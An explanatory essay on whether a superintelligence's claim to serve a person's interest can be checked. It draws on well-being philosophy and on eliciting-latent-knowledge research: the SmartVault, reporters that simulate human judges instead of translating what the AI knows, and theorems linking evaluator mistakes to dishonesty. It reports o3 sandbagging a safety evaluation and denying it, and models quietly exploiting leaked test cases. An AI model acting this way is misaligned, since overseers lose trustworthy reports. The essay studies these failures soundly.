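# Can a superintelligence honestly answer "are you acting in my interest?" in a way people could check?

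## What the question asks, and what it would take to check the answer

A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds every human in all the cognitive work that matters to the case at hand. Anyone who relied on one to run a hospital or a power grid would eventually want to ask it, "Are you acting in my interest?" People already ask similar questions of doctors and lawyers whose work they can't judge. They can rely on the answers because a second doctor can review the first, courts can punish fraud, and a patient can usually follow what an explanation is about even if she couldn't have produced it. With a superintelligence, all these safeguards weaken. No human reviewer is its equal, and its reasons may depend on ideas that no human has had.

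The questioner is the person or group, much less capable than the AI, who asks the question and must decide whether to accept the answer. The questioner may be unable to decide for two different reasons. The AI may withhold something it knows that bears on the answer, or the AI may withhold nothing, and the questioner may still lack the concepts needed to judge what it says. Making the AI honest addresses only the first problem.

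### Honest, truthful and checked answers

An answer is honest if it reports what the speaker believes and truthful if it is true, so it can be one without being the other. An answer is checked if the questioner accepts it for reasons that probably would not have held if it were false.

An answer can be honest, truthful or checked without being either of the other two. Suppose a resident asks a clerk at the waterworks whether the tap water is free of lead, and the clerk says it is. In the first case, the clerk has read last year's log and believes the water is clean, but is wrong, and the resident takes the clerk's word for it. The answer is only honest. In the second, the clerk has misread the log, believes there is lead, and denies it to avoid a fuss, but the water happens to be clean. If the resident again takes the clerk's word, the answer is only truthful. In the third, the clerk lies,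 the water does contain lead, and the resident tests it with a kit that detects lead in 95 out of 100 contaminated samples but misses it in hers. The answer has been checked, but it is neither honest nor truthful.

A check, then, gives the questioner grounds for believing an answer, but even with good grounds she will sometimes believe a false one. The kit's 5 per cent is the chance that a false assurance passes. The chance that an assurance which passed is false also depends on how often the clerk's assurances are false. If half of them are false, and the kit always passes clean water, just under 5 per cent of the assurances that pass are false. If 19 in 20 are false, nearly half of those that pass are false. The more reason a questioner has to distrust the speaker, the stricter the check she needs.

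*Truthful AI* (2021) calls a system "undeluded" if it believes only, or almost only, true things. An honest and undeluded speaker will be truthful, so a speaker who isn't truthful lacks at least one of those qualities. Full honesty may be achievable for an AI even though full truthfulness isn't, because anyone who makes a great many statements will get some of them wrong.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, put honesty and truthfulness into mathematics. They imagine an AI that answers questions about some variable $Y$, for instance whether the sun shone on a place whose weather station records only temperature, rainfall and wind. The answer $y$ is truthful if and only if $Y = y$. It is honest if and only if $y$ is the value that the AI's own model of the world makes most probable, given what the AI has observed:

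$$\Pr\nolimits_{A}(Y = y \mid \text{observations}) \;\ge\; \Pr\nolimits_{A}(Y = \hat{y} \mid \text{observations}) \quad \text{for every alternative } \hat{y}.$$

An AI that gives "yes" a probability of 51 per cent can therefore honestly answer "yes" to a yes-or-no question, but a questioner with a lot at stake would also want to know the probability.

Friedl and colleagues also prove that, in suitable environments, if an AI is in a position to guess $Y$ correctly, then above some threshold of capability its best guesses are always right. Its honest answers are then exactly the truthful ones. Where this result holds, making a superintelligence honest would also make it truthful. But the proof assumes that the AI's model contains the same variables as the real environment, and that the question refers to one of them in a language both sides share. They explicitly leave out concept mismatch,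 where the AI divides up the world differently from the people questioning it, and suspect that the problem may be hard even to define in that case.

All of this assumes that the AI has beliefs and that someone can find out what they are. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty in language models, treats a model's belief as the answer it gives to a factual question when nothing is pushing it to lie, provided its answers to related questions agree. It then measures honesty by comparing the model's statements with its beliefs, and accuracy by comparing its beliefs with the facts. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) similarly distinguishes dishonesty from incompetence, and warns that honesty is "operationally undefined" where researchers have no insight into what a model assesses as true. The MASK method would be hard to apply to the question about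 interests. Researchers can ask a model for the capital of France in a setting that gives it no reason to lie. Such a setting is much harder to find when the question is whether an AI serves its users, because people will keep using it or switch it off depending on what they conclude.

A speaker can also deceive while saying only what they believe. Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward (2026), in *Honesty and Its Limits*, borrow a case from Coleman and Kay. John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week. Mary replies that Valentino has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks. This is true and Mary believes it, but she had a date with him the night before. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues conclude that honesty takes more than sincere assertion. On their account, an act is honest towards someone insofar as it gives that person objective reasons to trust the agent to cooperate in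 their shared activity. What a speaker can honestly say then depends partly on what the listener has at stake. By that standard, a bare "yes" from a speaker who is only 51 per cent confident would be dishonest if it concerned a town's drinking water, since listeners who knew how thin the evidence was would not rely on it.

The narrow definition is still better for analyzing the exchange, because it separates what a speaker believes from how much the speaker volunteers. Another weakness, which Nejati-Mehr and colleagues report from *Truthful AI*, is that a system required only to say what it believes has an incentive to believe whatever it would be useful to say.

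### Two claims inside one "yes"

"Yes, I am acting in your interest" contains two claims, a motive claim about what the AI is aiming at and a consequence claim about how its actions will turn out for the questioner. Either can be true without the other. An eighteenth-century physician who bled a feverish patient out of real concern could truthfully make the motive claim, even though the patient got worse. A surgeon who operates superbly but cares only about the fee could truthfully make only the consequence claim.

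Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has a widely used definition of alignment that depends only on the AI's motive. On the podcast AXRP (2021), he described intent alignment as the property that an AI "is trying to do what you want it to do". An AI can meet this definition and still fail at what it is trying to do. Christiano's essay *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* acknowledges that the definition is imprecise and that it is unclear how words like "intention" and "motive" apply to an AI. Christiano thinks it is a mistake to equate an AI's motive with the objective its developers optimised it for. Evolution optimised humans for reproductive fitness, but it would be wrong to conclude that humans are trying to maximise their fitness. He finds "what H wants", where H is the human, even more troublesome than "trying".

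The two claims call for different evidence. One could test the consequence claim, at least in principle, by waiting to see what happens. Good results are much weaker evidence for the motive claim, because an AI with quite different aims may have reason to produce them for as long as they suit it. A helper with a good motive can still fail through incompetence, but that is unlikely for a superintelligence. If it is trying to serve me, whether the results are good for me therefore depends mainly on what it thinks serving me means.

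### What "my interest" could mean

Philosophers treat this as a question about well-being, meaning what is good for a person as opposed to good in general. Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) divides theories of well-being into three kinds, a division that *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* calls now standard. On hedonistic theories, the best thing for someone is whatever would make her life happiest. On desire-fulfilment theories, it is whatever would best fulfil her desires. On objective list theories, certain things are good or bad for her whether or not she wants them.

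Reading "my interest" as "what I want now" is hard to defend, although it is the simplest reading and suits a questioner, who knows her present wants better than most outsiders do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* describes an angry adolescent who holds a gun to his own head and wants to pull the trigger to get back at his mother for forbidding him to go to a nightclub. Pulling the trigger would satisfy his strongest present desire, but it is not in his interest.

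A second reading is that my life goes well to the extent that it contains certain goods, such as friendship, knowledge or good health. Hedonism fits here too, as a list with one item. A questioner can check this kind of answer item by item if she knows what is on the list and can measure each item. Critics call such lists élitist because they seem to imply that something can be good for people who neither want it nor enjoy it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that only reflective judgement can settle what goes on the list, so its contents may depend on who writes it. A superintelligence might, on reflection, include items that no human would recognise.

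The third reading starts from a person's present desires and tries to correct them. In the encyclopedia's example, an orphan monk who entered the monastery as a small child is offered a choice between staying and working outside as a cook or a gardener. He stays because he has "no conception" of the other two lives, though one of them might have been better for him. The natural correction is to define his interest as what he would want if he knew what all three lives were like.

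Peter Railton's 1986 version is the most careful of these. In the passage quoted in the blog post *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007), Railton imagines giving an actual individual, A, unlimited powers of thought and imagination and complete information about himself and his circumstances. We then ask this improved self, A+, what he would want A to want if he were in A's position, rather than what he wants for himself. Accounts of this family are called "ideal adviser" accounts because they rely on the informed self's advice. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, shows why the informed self's own wants are the wrong guide with the example of a labourer whose fully informed self has learned mathematics and discovered the joy of proving theorems. That self's desire for hard problems has little bearing on what would make the labourer's life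 go well. A LessWrong essay that crazy88 co-wrote gives a more everyday example: someone who wants to see a film should look up the showing times, but her fully informed self already knows them and has no desire to look them up. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, counts Sidgwick, Rawls and Harsanyi among the philosophers who have endorsed or developed full-information accounts.

Such an adviser may not be possible. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, called the approach unworkable. As crazy88 and a co-author lay out Sobel's argument, some lives can only be evaluated by someone who has lived them, and living one life can leave a person unable to experience another without bias. So the adviser would have to live each life in turn, forget it before starting the next, and recover all the memories at the end. But suddenly remembering a life, with an outlook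 shaped by a thousand others, may be nothing like living it. The process might also drive the adviser mad. An adviser who has known perfection might decide that the limited person asking for help would be better off dead. And because a person's outlook changes over time, idealising her from different moments could produce advisers who disagree.

Connie Rosati reached a similar conclusion by a different argument. According to Norlin's (1995) review of her paper, she compares a life of sympathetic attention to others with a life of resolute obtuseness. A normal person can fully appreciate either life only if she is already a certain sort of person. An adviser who could appreciate both would have to be so changeable that she would have no personality left to make her prefer one to the other. Norlin objects that this shows only that the ideal adviser is hard to imagine, not that one is impossible.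 He also points out that the argument applies only to accounts that require *full* information. Someone who defined a person's good as what she would want if she knew everything she is *capable* of knowing could accept Rosati's whole argument.

According to other replies, an AI that wants to help someone needs only a decent estimate of her good, not a definition of it, and crazy88 and the co-author suggest that it could simulate many versions of her, from various starting points and along various paths, and have them vote and trade. They think this parliament avoids Sobel's worries about discordant voices and amnesia, though perhaps not his worry about the adviser who would rather see her dead. Sobel himself later defended idealisation in general, arguing that it gives the chooser a more accurate understanding of what each option would be like. So the third reading is still defensible despite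 these objections, and of the three it comes closest to what people seem to mean when they ask someone wiser to look after them.

This reading also makes the answer hardest for the questioner to check. If my interest is what my fully informed self would want me to want, then "yes" is true if and only if that self would endorse the plan. I can't consult her, and I lack the knowledge I would need to make her judgement myself. Sobel mentions the common complaint that nobody could know much about what a highly idealised agent would want. A superintelligence might know, but if it tells me what my informed self would say, I have another answer to check and no better means of checking it. There is also more than one way to idealise a person. *On the limits of idealized values*, an essay by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, lists several: giving the person all the relevant information, acquainting them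 vividly with the facts, taking them to the end point of some process of reflection or negotiation, and removing their biases. Different procedures may give different verdicts, so an AI that reports one verdict has already chosen a procedure on the questioner's behalf.

Shemmer proposes a constraint that would help. The informed self should give no advice that she couldn't justify, at least in principle, to the actual self or to someone the actual self has good reason to trust. Without that, Shemmer writes, advice "becomes an imposition". Under this constraint, a plan that nobody could justify to the questioner or to anyone she has good reason to trust could not count as being in her interest, and a superintelligence that claimed otherwise would be wrong. But Shemmer also shows that the constraint excludes too much. Suppose I have only ever eaten chocolate ice cream, and my informed self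 has found that vanilla is wonderful. She can't justify vanilla to me by appealing to anything I already want, so vanilla doesn't count as part of my good, though nearly everyone would say that I'm missing something.

### A town and its water

Suppose a superintelligence runs a town's water supply and proposes to add an unfamiliar treatment. The residents ask whether this is in their interest, and it says yes. It might have in mind Plan A, which is harmless, or Plan B, which leaves the residents healthy by every measure they have but alters their later judgement through a process they have no concept of.

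Understanding the words "alters your later judgement" doesn't give the residents the concept they lack. Schooling, coffee and a good night's sleep also alter later judgement, and few people would refuse the water just because it did the same. Whether the residents would mind the alteration under Plan B depends on the process, which they can't grasp. They also can't tell the plans apart by results, because their instruments read the same under both. Mahran (2026) proves the general point in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, showing that if two situations look the same to a judge, any verdict the judge computes from what it perceives is the same for both.

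Whether "yes" is true depends on how we read "interest". On the present-desire reading, both plans give the residents the clean water and good health they want. The residents probably also want nobody to tamper with their minds, but it's unclear whether that desire covers a process they have never conceived of. On the list reading, Plan B passes if the list includes only health and comfort, but it may fail if the list also includes autonomy, as some philosophers think it should. On the ideal-adviser reading, the answer depends on whether the residents would accept the process if they understood it, and many would probably refuse.

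Under Plan B, Sobel's series of advisers, one for each starting point, becomes a practical problem for the ideal-adviser reading as well as a theoretical one, because the treatment changes the people the later advisers would be based on. Idealised versions of today's residents may reject the plan, while idealised versions of the residents in ten years may approve of it. The residents' contentment in ten years would be poor evidence for either verdict, since the plan would have helped to produce it. An AI that says "you will thank me for this" may be both honest and correct, and the residents would still have no reason to agree.

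The motive claim can be true or false under either plan. An AI might choose Plan A for a purpose of its own that happens not to harm the town. Its "yes" would then be true about consequences and false about motive. Or it might choose Plan B out of something like devotion, having concluded that the altered judgement is an improvement. The motive claim would then be true, at least by the AI's own idea of the residents' good, but the residents would want to dispute the consequence claim if they could. The AI might also answer as Mary answered John, by saying "Every test your doctors know how to run will find you in good health." That is true of Plan B, the AI believes it, and it would reassure the residents.

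### Four ways the exchange can fail

Between the residents' question and an answer they could check, four separate things can go wrong.

1. *The AI does not know.* It has modelled the chemistry thoroughly and the effect on judgement badly, and it sincerely reports that the treatment is harmless. The residents get an honest answer that is false. Great capability makes this rarer, but only where the AI is in a position to work out the fact in question, and a fact about what someone would want after an impossible education may not be one of those.

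2. *The AI misreports.* It knows what Plan B does and says "yes" regardless, or picks true sentences that leave the wrong impression. The standard thought experiment here is the SmartVault, an AI-guarded vault whose cameras can go on showing a diamond after a thief has taken it.

3. *The AI's reasons cannot be put in the questioner's terms.* It is willing to say everything, and nothing it can say in the residents' language separates Plan B from Plan A. It holds nothing back, and they are no better placed to judge than before they asked.

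4. *The reasons can be put in those terms, but the questioner cannot test them.* The AI explains that Plan B will make people slightly readier to accept whichever option they hear first, and that this will do them no harm. Everyone in town understands the sentence. To find out whether the harmless part is true they would need decades, or a second town, or a calculation that no human could follow. One of Shemmer's examples has the same structure on a small scale: an informed self reports that a mango gives precisely the delight I once got from a certain ice cream. I know what is being claimed, and I have no way to compare that self's delight with mine.

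These failures can occur together. An AI may be wrong about one effect of a treatment, silent about another and unable to express a third. The failures also look alike to the residents, since each can lead to the same confident "yes", but they need different remedies. An AI that doesn't know needs to find out more, and one that misreports needs different training or closer monitoring. Where the terms are missing, someone has to teach the residents new ones, if that is possible, and where a test is missing, someone has to devise one. Perfect honesty would fix the misreporting but not the other three failures.

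## When the AI knows the answer and does not report it

An honest AI would report what it knows, but nobody knows how to train an AI that is certain to be honest. During training, developers reward some answers and penalise others. They can't see what the AI believes, so they reward the answers they think are true. When the AI can work out a fact that the developers can't, they may reward it for giving the answer they believe instead of the correct one.

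Such facts are latent for the developers, who can't observe them and have to infer them from something else. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training a capable AI to report honestly what it knows about them. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) set out the problem in the form that later researchers have taken up. ARC, the research organisation that published it, called the problem central to alignment.

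Language models already fail to report things they have done. *Eliciting secret knowledge from language models* describes how OpenAI's o3 model deliberately underperformed on a fictional safety evaluation, then denied it when asked. It also describes other models that used leaked test cases to solve coding problems and didn't mention it. Researchers could document these cases because they had another way to find out what the models had done, which someone questioning a superintelligence may not have.

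### The diamond and the camera

The SmartVault of Christiano and colleagues is an imaginary building that guards a diamond with a vast array of sensors and mechanical devices. Its owners can watch the room through a camera, but they can't operate the devices well enough to stop a clever thief, so they leave that to an AI. The AI chooses its actions as follows:

1. A trained model called the predictor takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions. It outputs the footage that the camera would record if the AI carried out that sequence.
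2. People watch examples of predicted footage and say whether the outcome looks good. Developers train another model to predict these judgements.
3. The AI searches through many sequences for one whose predicted footage people would approve of, and carries it out.

Most of the sequences are too complicated for people to follow. People judge only the footage, so a sequence that only makes the diamond look safe scores as well as one that keeps it safe. The winning sequence might swap the diamond for a fake or feed the camera a false picture. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), a plain-language account, gives the example of a thief who tapes a photograph of the diamond over the lens. The AI gets the same rating whether it lets him do this or stops him.

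Christiano and colleagues think the owners should install more cameras, but a sophisticated enough plan might defeat any number of them. If the owners keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from their own security system, they are in an arms race with that system.

The owners' best hope is that the system already contains the information they need. Suppose a sequence of actions ends with the diamond gone and the camera showing a recording of it. A predictor that did not account for the tampering would predict footage of an empty pedestal, so one that predicts the footage correctly must in some way represent what has happened to the camera. The owners would therefore like to ask it, "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" If the answer is "no", they can reject the plan without learning how the theft would have worked.

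Whether the diamond is gone is a far easier question than "Are you acting in my interest?" It concerns one physical object, and everybody understands what "gone" means. Christiano and colleagues chose it for that reason, and they aim only to handle questions that people already understand. If the owners can't get a trustworthy answer about the diamond, they have little hope of getting one about their interests.

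### Two ways to compute an answer

The developers add a reporter, an extra output that uses the predictor's internal computation to answer people's questions in ordinary language. They train it on easy cases, rewarding it for correct answers. For instance, they let a weak AI run the vault, so that any tampering is crude enough for people to spot. They hope the reporter will still answer correctly when a stronger AI runs the vault and people can no longer tell what happened.

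To work out what the reporter might learn, Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor and the humans both reason with Bayesian networks. A Bayesian network is a set of variables joined by arrows, where an arrow from one variable to another means that the second depends on the first. The human network might have a variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "in the vault" and "in the robber's bag". The predictor's network might instead have a variable for every point in space, whose value is whatever occupies that point. Real AI systems are messier, but Christiano and colleagues want a training method that works however the AI reasons, so a method that fails in this simple case isn't good enough.

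Training could produce a direct translator, a reporter that converts what the predictor has inferred about its own variables into human variables. To locate the diamond, it finds the points in space that the diamond occupies and checks whether they lie above the pedestal. Its answer depends on where the predictor represents the diamond as being.

Another is the human simulator. It takes only the earlier footage, the actions and the predicted footage, which is what a human judge would see. It then runs the human network on this evidence and reports what a person would conclude. It does not use the predictor's information about the diamond itself.

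| What happens in the vault | What people conclude | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The thief fails and the diamond stays | "It's there" | "It's there" | "It's there" |
| The thief rips out the camera and takes the diamond | "It's gone" | "It's gone" | "It's gone" |
| The thief takes the diamond and the camera shows a perfect fake picture | "It's there" | "It's gone" | "It's there" |

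The developers can label only cases like those in the top two rows, where people can tell what happened. People would reach the correct conclusion in those cases, so the two reporters give the same answers and get the same scores.

A human simulator can't reveal hidden information, because it tells people only what they would have concluded anyway. If the superintelligence that runs the town's water answered this way, it would tell the residents "yes" under both Plan A and Plan B, because their instruments read the same under both. The answer would seem to draw on the superintelligence's far greater knowledge, but it would only repeat what the residents already believed.

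### Mistakes in the labels

Labelling errors favour the simulator. Suppose a case from the bottom row gets into the training data and somebody labels it "It's there". The translator loses points for answering correctly, while the simulator copies the mistake and loses none. Astral Codex Ten points out that once a single label is wrong, "tell the truth" no longer fits all the data, but "say what the questioner thinks is true" still does.

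How much this matters depends on the kind of error. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) argues that models learn to fit errors that follow a pattern, such as a habit of rewarding agreement, because one simple rule then accounts for many labels. The researchers told the model, in each training prompt, how unreliable its evaluator was. In one experiment, a language model judged whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was correct. Rejecting a wrong answer earned a reward of 1, and endorsing it earned between 0.5 and 1.5, depending on how suggestible the prompt said the evaluator was. The researchers then tested the model with a description it had never seen in training, of an evaluator who was not suggestible at all. It wrongly agreed with the user 21.6 per cent of the time, against 47.9 per cent for a model trained without the descriptions.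 The 21.6 per cent is an average of nine training runs that varied widely, and in three of them the model kept its habit of agreeing.

The result is encouraging for flaws that developers can describe. In the addition experiment, the researchers had set the evaluator's suggestibility themselves, so the descriptions were accurate. But a SmartVault's owners don't know which of their labels are wrong, or why.

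Christiano and colleagues are still fairly optimistic about handling errors in the labels. They suggest penalising an answer only when people are confident that another is better, training an AI critic to point out possible mistakes in labels, and rechecking any label that has an unusually large effect on the reporter. If training already favoured the translator for some other reason, a few errors might not outweigh that preference. They see a greater obstacle when every label is correct and the two reporters do equally well in training.

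Labeling harder cases could help distinguish a reporter that says what the AI knows from one that simulates the people watching the camera. A human operator could run the vault herself, tamper with the camera in a way that fools the watchers, and then label the case truthfully. A reporter that simulates the watchers would get her cases wrong. But training could instead produce a reporter that simulates a much more careful watcher. If operators could think of a hundred ways to hack the camera, a reporter that checked for all hundred would match every label they gave. It would still fail on an attack that exploits physics no human understands, and operators could not put such an attack in the training data except by accident.

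### Penalising the human simulator

Developers may be able to distinguish the two reporters by how they compute their answers, even if the answers don't distinguish them. They can add a penalty to the training score for some feature of the reporter, so that when two reporters answer the labelled questions equally well, training favours the one with the smaller penalty.

Complexity is a natural feature to penalise, because a direct translator sounds much simpler than a human simulator. The translator needs only a rule for finding each human concept among the predictor's variables, while the simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason about the world.

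The counterexample is a very large predictor. The complexity of the simulator is some fixed amount $c$, which depends on the human model and not on the predictor. The complexity of the translator, $t(n)$, can grow with the size $n$ of the predictor's network. The penalty favours the translator only while

$$t(n) < c.$$

Christiano and colleagues consider asking a predictor how many people are in a room. If the predictor represents the room as solid bodies, the rule for counting people may be short. If it represents the room as molecules, atoms or fields, each further layer makes the rule longer, until simulating a human becomes simpler. They acknowledge that the example isn't realistic and that physics doesn't have endless layers, but they think other mismatches could have the same effect. One would expect the mismatch to be largest in a superintelligence.

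Developers could penalise computation instead. A human simulator has to reason through the human network from the evidence to answer even one easy question, while a translator can look up the result of reasoning that the predictor has already done. The translator's advantage might grow as the predictor gets larger.

The counterexample is weaker here, but it still applies. In a network of $10^{13}$ variables, the translator may have to consult a great many of them to look up one fact. The simulator's reasoning takes a lot of computation only if the training questions require hard inferences. Some inferences, such as recovering a message from its encrypted form, are prohibitively hard, but the predictor couldn't make them either, so cases that depend on them would give the translator no advantage. The developers would need training questions that are hard for the simulator and easy for the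 translator. Christiano and colleagues could neither construct such a set nor rule one out, and they thought this approach more promising than the other.

ARC then ran a contest for new ideas. According to Astral Codex Ten, it drew 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes totalling $274,000, but no proposal settled the problem. In 2021 Christiano had given perhaps a 50 per cent chance that a solution exists for the worst case. By April 2022 Mark Xu put the chance of finding one at about a third. He wrote that nine months of work had mostly ruled out a simple trick but had not revealed a fundamental obstruction.

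Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute objected that the approach assumes gradual change. If an AI's abilities jumped and it invented new abstractions, a reporter trained on its earlier ways of thinking could suddenly stop working. A reporter that kept up would also have to be very capable, and someone would then have to make sure that the reporter stayed honest. The objection applies directly to a superintelligence, because it may well have changed a great deal since anyone could last check its answers.

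### Two theorems about training by feedback

Christiano and colleagues' counterexamples are stories about what might go wrong, and Friedl and colleagues turned part of the argument into theorems. They represent the world as a causal model, a network whose arrows run from causes to effects, with extra nodes for the AI's answer and the reward it earns. They represent the AI's beliefs as a second causal model, which may be wrong. An honest answer reports those beliefs.

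Developers can't simply reward honesty or truth, because they can base a reward only on things they observe. If they can't observe $Y$, the variable they are asking about, no arrow can run from $Y$ to the reward. The most they can do is have an evaluator $E$ form a best guess about $Y$ and reward the AI for agreeing with that guess.

Friedl and colleagues use the example of an AI that learns to say whether pieces of computer code are correct. An engineer reads each piece and labels it, and the AI earns a reward of 1 when its answer matches the label and 0 when it doesn't. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pattern in the code looks harmless but usually hides a fault. Of every 100 pieces that contain the pattern, 90 are faulty, but the engineer labels 95 of them correct. The honest answer for a piece with this pattern is "faulty", but an AI that has learned both facts will earn the reward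 95 times in 100 if it answers "correct" and only 5 times if it answers "faulty".

Friedl and colleagues call this a learnable mistake. An evaluator makes one if, for some question in training, the evaluator's most probable verdict differs from the most probable truth, given what the AI can see:

$$\arg\max_y \Pr(E = y \mid \text{observations}) \;\neq\; \arg\max_y \Pr(Y = y \mid \text{observations}).$$

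They prove that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every AI that earns the highest expected training reward is dishonest. The proof follows the engineer's case. The AI gives the answer on the left of the inequality because that answer earns the highest reward. But an AI capable enough to earn that reward must also have a nearly accurate model of the world, so it believes the answer on the right.

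Random mistakes do less harm. If the engineer mislabels 5 pieces in every 100 at random, each label is still more likely to be right than wrong, so the AI does best by honestly reporting its own best guess.

Suppose the developers remove from the training data every piece of code that the engineer could misjudge, so that all the remaining labels are true. Training might still produce either an AI that says whether the code is correct or one that says what the engineer would think, because both would match every label. If someone later submits code with a fault too subtle for the engineer to find, the first AI will call it faulty and the second will call it correct.

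Friedl and colleagues prove that this risk is general. Suppose the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, and the training method doesn't favor one AI over another if both get perfect scores. Training may then produce an AI that imitates the evaluator, so even perfect feedback during training can't guarantee an honest AI.

Friedl and colleagues explain why the incentives economists use to get people to reveal what they privately know don't solve this problem for AI. In a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, for example, bidders do best by bidding what the object is worth to them. The auctioneer has to hand over the object every time, so the incentive is always there. An AI in everyday use may get no reward for an honest answer and no penalty for a dishonest one, so its honesty has to carry over from training to situations where nothing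 enforces it.

### What the theorems assume

The result about perfect feedback depends heavily on how Friedl and colleagues define "indifferent". They call a training method indifferent between two AIs if, for all the developers know, it may produce either. The theorem is therefore close to the claim that developers who can't rule out an imitator can't be certain of avoiding one. It doesn't establish how likely an imitator is, so someone could accept it and still expect honest AIs nearly every time.

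It does show that a guarantee would require a reason to prefer the honest AI other than its answers in training. The penalties on complexity and computation were attempts to supply such a reason. Methods that look inside the model for what it believes are another attempt, and the theorems don't rule them out.

The result about learnable mistakes guarantees dishonesty only for an AI that collects all the available reward, and real training stops short of that. Harris and colleagues cite experiments by Burns and colleagues (2023) in which a strong model trained on a weaker model's labels avoided some, but not all, of the weaker model's errors. A real AI might likewise be honest even if that loses it a little reward. The proof also assumes that the AI's answer affects only its reward. People who ask a superintelligence about their interests will act on what it says, so the theorem doesn't strictly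 cover them. This is not very reassuring, because an AI whose answers have consequences may have further reasons to misreport.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, propose to do without the evaluator. They would rewrite the training text to separate facts from records of what people said. If an inspector writes that a bridge is safe, the training data will contain "the inspector wrote that the bridge is safe", which is true even if the bridge is unsafe. The AI has to treat "the bridge is safe" as a separate statement and estimate its probability as part of explaining why the inspector wrote that. People could then ask the AI whether the bridge is safe instead of what an inspector would say.

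This would build the difference between translating and simulating into the grammar of the training data. Whether it would work depends on what the AI comes to mean by "the bridge is safe". Bengio and colleagues assume that facts will usually give the most compact explanation of what people write, a premise they say researchers still have to validate. Where people share a mistake, "people believe that the bridge is safe" may explain their writings better than any fact about the bridge does. If the AI used "the bridge is safe" to mean that people believe it is, it would be a human simulator again. Direct measurements in the data should help prevent this, though less so for things nobody can measure. Bengio and colleagues have specified what the rewriting must achieve, but not an algorithm for it. They also concede that ELK is "not fully resolved", because the network might hold beliefs that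 it can't put into statements at all.

Both theorems also assume that the AI and its developers share one set of variables. That assumption holds well enough for the diamond and the code, since the owners know what a missing diamond is and the engineer knows what a fault is. It fails for Plan B, because the AI has a variable for the process that would alter the residents' judgement and the residents don't, so they can't name that process in a question.

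## When nothing is hidden and the questioner lacks the concepts

Suppose the developers have solved misreporting, and the superintelligence that runs the town's water answers through a direct translator, which puts its beliefs into human concepts. The AI doesn't want to mislead anyone, and the residents know this. They ask whether Plan B is in their interest, and the AI says yes. They still don't learn about the process that will alter their judgement, because the translator has no human concept for it.

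### What an honest translation leaves out

A translator needs a rule that takes each situation the AI can describe and gives the matching situation in human terms. Call the AI's set of situations $S'$, the human set $S$, and the rule $c$. A situation here is a whole course of events, including what happens later. When the AI believes that $s'$ is the case and someone asks a question $q$, the translator works out $c(s')$ and answers as a person would who knew that $c(s')$ was the case:

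$$\text{answer}(q, s') = \text{HumanAnswer}\big(q,\, c(s')\big), \qquad c : S' \to S.$$

A superintelligence will usually draw finer distinctions than people do, so $c$ has to map many of its situations onto a single human one. If $c$ maps Plan A and Plan B onto the same human situation, the translator gives the same answers under both plans to every question the residents can ask, so cross-examining it can't reveal which plan it is following. A direct translator and a human simulator would answer differently about a stolen diamond but the same way about Plan B. The translator would say "yes" because nothing is wrong in the human situation that $c$ assigns to Plan B.

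Much of what $c$ drops can be lost without harm. A doctor in 1750 might ask a perfect translator about two wells, one of which contains typhoid bacteria. The translator couldn't tell her about bacteria, but it could tell her which well will give people fevers and kill them. She could then choose the safe well without knowing why it is safe.

The example suggests that something nobody understands is a problem only if it has consequences people do understand, which is a general reason for optimism. Even interference with the mind may have such consequences. Suppose tiny machines in people's brains bias events that look random, so that over the years more and more people decide to devote their lives to making paperclips. An AI that planned this must have worked out the result. If it is honest, it can report that something in the water will make people favour paperclips, and people can object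 without understanding the machines.

For Plan B, this works if the residents can recognise the result as bad. They probably can if the AI is steering them towards some purpose of its own, but it is harder if the AI sincerely regards the change as an improvement. Good teaching also changes people's judgement. People distinguish it from manipulation partly by how the change happens, and the translator has to leave that information out.

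An AI's concepts could differ from ours in several ways. Christiano and colleagues find it useful to picture an AI that thinks in atoms where people think in solid objects, though they doubt that real mismatches will look like that. An AI might instead forecast events using principles about how ideas spread, without representing what any individual prefers. They worry most about mismatches too messy for the AI's concepts to be described as higher-level or lower-level than ours. In 2021 they saw possible signs of this in large language models, whose inner workings they could only partly recognise.

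People can also have a concept for which the AI has no counterpart. Friedl and colleagues ask what it would even mean to answer a question about such a concept honestly. Christiano and colleagues discuss people who blame the flu on miasma, or bad air, and question an AI that knows about viruses. If ten guests fall ill after a party, Christiano and colleagues would like the AI to say that miasma was present, because something real produced the pattern that people use the word for. They would like it to say that there was no miasma if someone had instead poisoned the people on the guest list one by one. They admit that the boundaries between such cases are fuzzy.

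A superintelligence's understanding of people might contain several concepts that overlap with "my interest" but none that matches it. The AI would then have to choose one of them before it could say "yes".

### Narrow questions, with the rest left for later

Christiano and colleagues work on a more limited problem than this one. What they call narrow elicitation covers questions that already mean something to the person asking and that would have an unambiguous answer for anyone who understood what was going on. A more ambitious method would explain new concepts, or tell people whether something they would disapprove of is influencing their decisions. Narrow elicitation would cover "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?", but "Are you acting in my interest?" needs the more ambitious method whenever the answer depends on Plan B.

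One of their examples shows how much a narrow reporter has to reveal. Alice asks Bob to pick a number between 1 and 10, and he says 7 because tiny machines in his brain have nudged a neuron. People expect no explanation for such a choice beyond chance, so a narrow reporter may call it random. Then Alice asks for the capital of France, and Bob says "Paris", but a machine has replaced the part of his brain that would have remembered this. People would ordinarily assume that he answered "Paris" because he learned it at school. That explanation is false here, so a narrow reporter must not endorse it, though it doesn't have to describe the machine.

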